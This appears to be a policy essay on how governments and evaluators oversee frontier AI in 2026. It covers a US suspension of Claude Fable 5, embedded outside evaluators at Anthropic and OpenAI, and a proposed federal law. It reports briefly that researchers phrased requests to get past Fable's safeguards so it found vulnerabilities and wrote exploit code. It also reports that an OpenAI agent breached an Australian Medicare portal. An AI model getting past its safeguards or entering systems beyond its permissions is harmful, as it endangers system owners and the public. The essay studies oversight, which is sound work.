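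| Arrangement | Who receives the finding | Must they answer it? | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission's AI Office | No | The Commission can request withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No |
| UK AISI tests | The developer and the British government | No | No |
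| US CAISI tests | The developer and the American government | No | CAISI cannot, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |

### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered". It called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance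 of new models.

Officials had 60 days to design the framework, so companies could not yet rely on it when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was the safeguarded model for general use, while Mythos went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity, as with the later 5.2 versions.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, in which the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered evidence only verbally.

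On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". However, the executive order had said that it did not require approval.

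### Whether a finding set it off

An evaluation finding seems to have prompted the action, though it came from another company, not a government institute. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had phrased requests in a way that got past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

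Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, removing Fable did little to protect anyone from the technique in the report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government may have known something it did not disclose.

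But the government's own testers do not seem to have provided a stronger reason. American officials and AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The finding still led Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, and CyberScoop reported that this would probably make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

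Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be for the government to act. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since started drafting a common scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on added ability. A shared scale would make arguments about severity easier to settle, but somebody would still have to decide which score leads to which action, and so far mainly the companies are writing the scale.

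### What rule governed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis "novel and uncertain". One regulation officials cited concerns military-intelligence users in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Officials also cited a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology.

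The main legal question is whether answering a user's prompt exports anything. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country. But a Fable user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers learned in training. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that potential access to a technology is not, alone, a release.

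The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover that version. A customer sued over the directive on 23 June.

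The export rules set no test for Fable to pass. A company cannot know how to resolve a concern until it learns what the concern is. In its June statement, Anthropic also argued that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

The power's one real advantage was speed. Anthropic had to comply immediately, and if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, waiting for a hearing could have done serious harm. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is that the president could use such a power to favour some companies and punish others. The administration was already fighting Anthropic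 in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the voluntary programme as in practice an involuntary system of preapproval. Critics on the left reached much the same conclusion.

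Officials reportedly finished the AI testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

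Secrecy could also discourage people from reporting findings. If a report of a minor weakness can take a model off the market for weeks, a company that finds one in a partner's model has a reason to keep quiet. A published threshold for shutdowns would let researchers report small problems without expecting one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outsiders in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, the nonprofit that had tested Mythos 5.2, would get access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish,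 but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly criticise the removals.

OpenAI's arrangement with its four embedded assessors, including METR, followed in November. OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4, usually to examine particular abilities before a release.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
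|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six staff | Inside the company, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | It can remove information in set categories | It can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power over a release | None | None |

Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show what it can do without such power. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in its share-offering statement that it had met the threshold. METR's review may have influenced that statement, although Anthropic could have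 reached the same view from its own data.

The second review was harder for readers to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only set categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

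Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee running the October inquiry, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly agreed with METR that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. It also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent a committee from reading it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

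Byrne's argument is persuasive because Anthropic had already trusted six outsiders with the material, and a committee that cannot see it has to take METR's judgement on trust. But a committee might leak the material, and Anthropic could not undo the damage.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not similar authority, since a bank examiner reports to an agency that can give the bank orders. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also notes that METR has a small staff and has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

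Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's public disagreement about the threshold is evidence that it is more independent than Gyges expected. The objection about revocable access still holds, because an evaluator that might lose its access has a reason to be lenient, and readers cannot easily tell whether it has been. A fixed-term contract or a law requiring access would reduce that pressure without giving evaluators a veto over releases.

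State laws could give published findings more force. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If METR found that a company had done so, the state's attorney general could use the finding as evidence, but only if the company had not redacted the relevant part.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

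For those three months, the people best placed to respond knew nothing about it. Whoever ran the portal could have looked for stolen data, repaired the weakness and warned other agencies. A government that runs a health insurance scheme presumably has somebody in charge of its security, so the main problem was that the information did not reach them, not a lack of ownership.

The laws described above would not have fixed this. Developers report to California under SB 53 and to Brussels under the European code, but neither requires them to tell a foreign government that their agent has broken into a public system. A minor intrusion into an Australian website could also easily fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, which mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk. Australia's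 data-breach law places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the breach, so a company that finds an intrusion in its logs ten weeks later can meet the deadline but still report it too late. Developers therefore also need to monitor their agents well enough to know which systems the agents have entered. After the containment failures of 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called for mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate serious cases, because companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

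The most useful addition would be a rule requiring developers to tell the victim directly, at the same time as they tell any regulator. The victim has the strongest reason to act and does not need to judge whether the incident was catastrophic. Agents visit so many websites that the rule would produce many trivial notices, but developers could limit them to cases where an agent got past an access control.

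### The dispute over a federal law

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part.

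The events of June are the best argument for involving a court. In court, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its concern, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that older models did the same thing. The Center for American Progress also wants judicial review, along with mandatory disclosure and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic had asked in June for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and the draft at least attempted to create one.

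The advocates' case is strongest on the standard of proof. Evaluations rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent. METR's conclusion that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, but that current risk was low, is typical and would not come close to meeting the test. Suppose delaying a model costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Under the cost-loss rule, delay is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1 per cent, but no judge would call such a danger imminent. The government would also have to prove its case with evidence that the developer holds. British offshore law instead makes the operator show that its platform is safe.

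However, making developers prove safety before every release would give officials a lot of power over which companies may sell their products. People who trust the regulator will probably prefer the offshore model, while those who expect it to punish its critics will prefer the court. The secrecy around the 2026 framework gives the second group good reason to worry.

Licensing evaluators could keep out those who are incompetent or too close to the companies, but it would also let a government exclude those whose findings it disliked. Congress could instead write independence rules into law. Anthropic already holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and a statute could require this of all evaluators.

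If Congress overrode state laws, companies would no longer have to follow different deadlines in California and New York. But this could remove working reporting duties before a federal agency was ready to replace them. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping the state rules in force until the federal ones take effect.

Anthropic's position has since changed. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI. Such a limit would apply when measured progress reached a certain rate, without anyone having to prove that disaster was close.

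Congress could also set different rules for short and long stops. A named official could be allowed to hold back a model for two weeks after meeting a fairly low standard of proof, and would have to give the developer written reasons at once. Any longer stop would need a court's approval and stronger evidence. Under these rules, the government could still have withdrawn Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to persuade a judge or let the model return.
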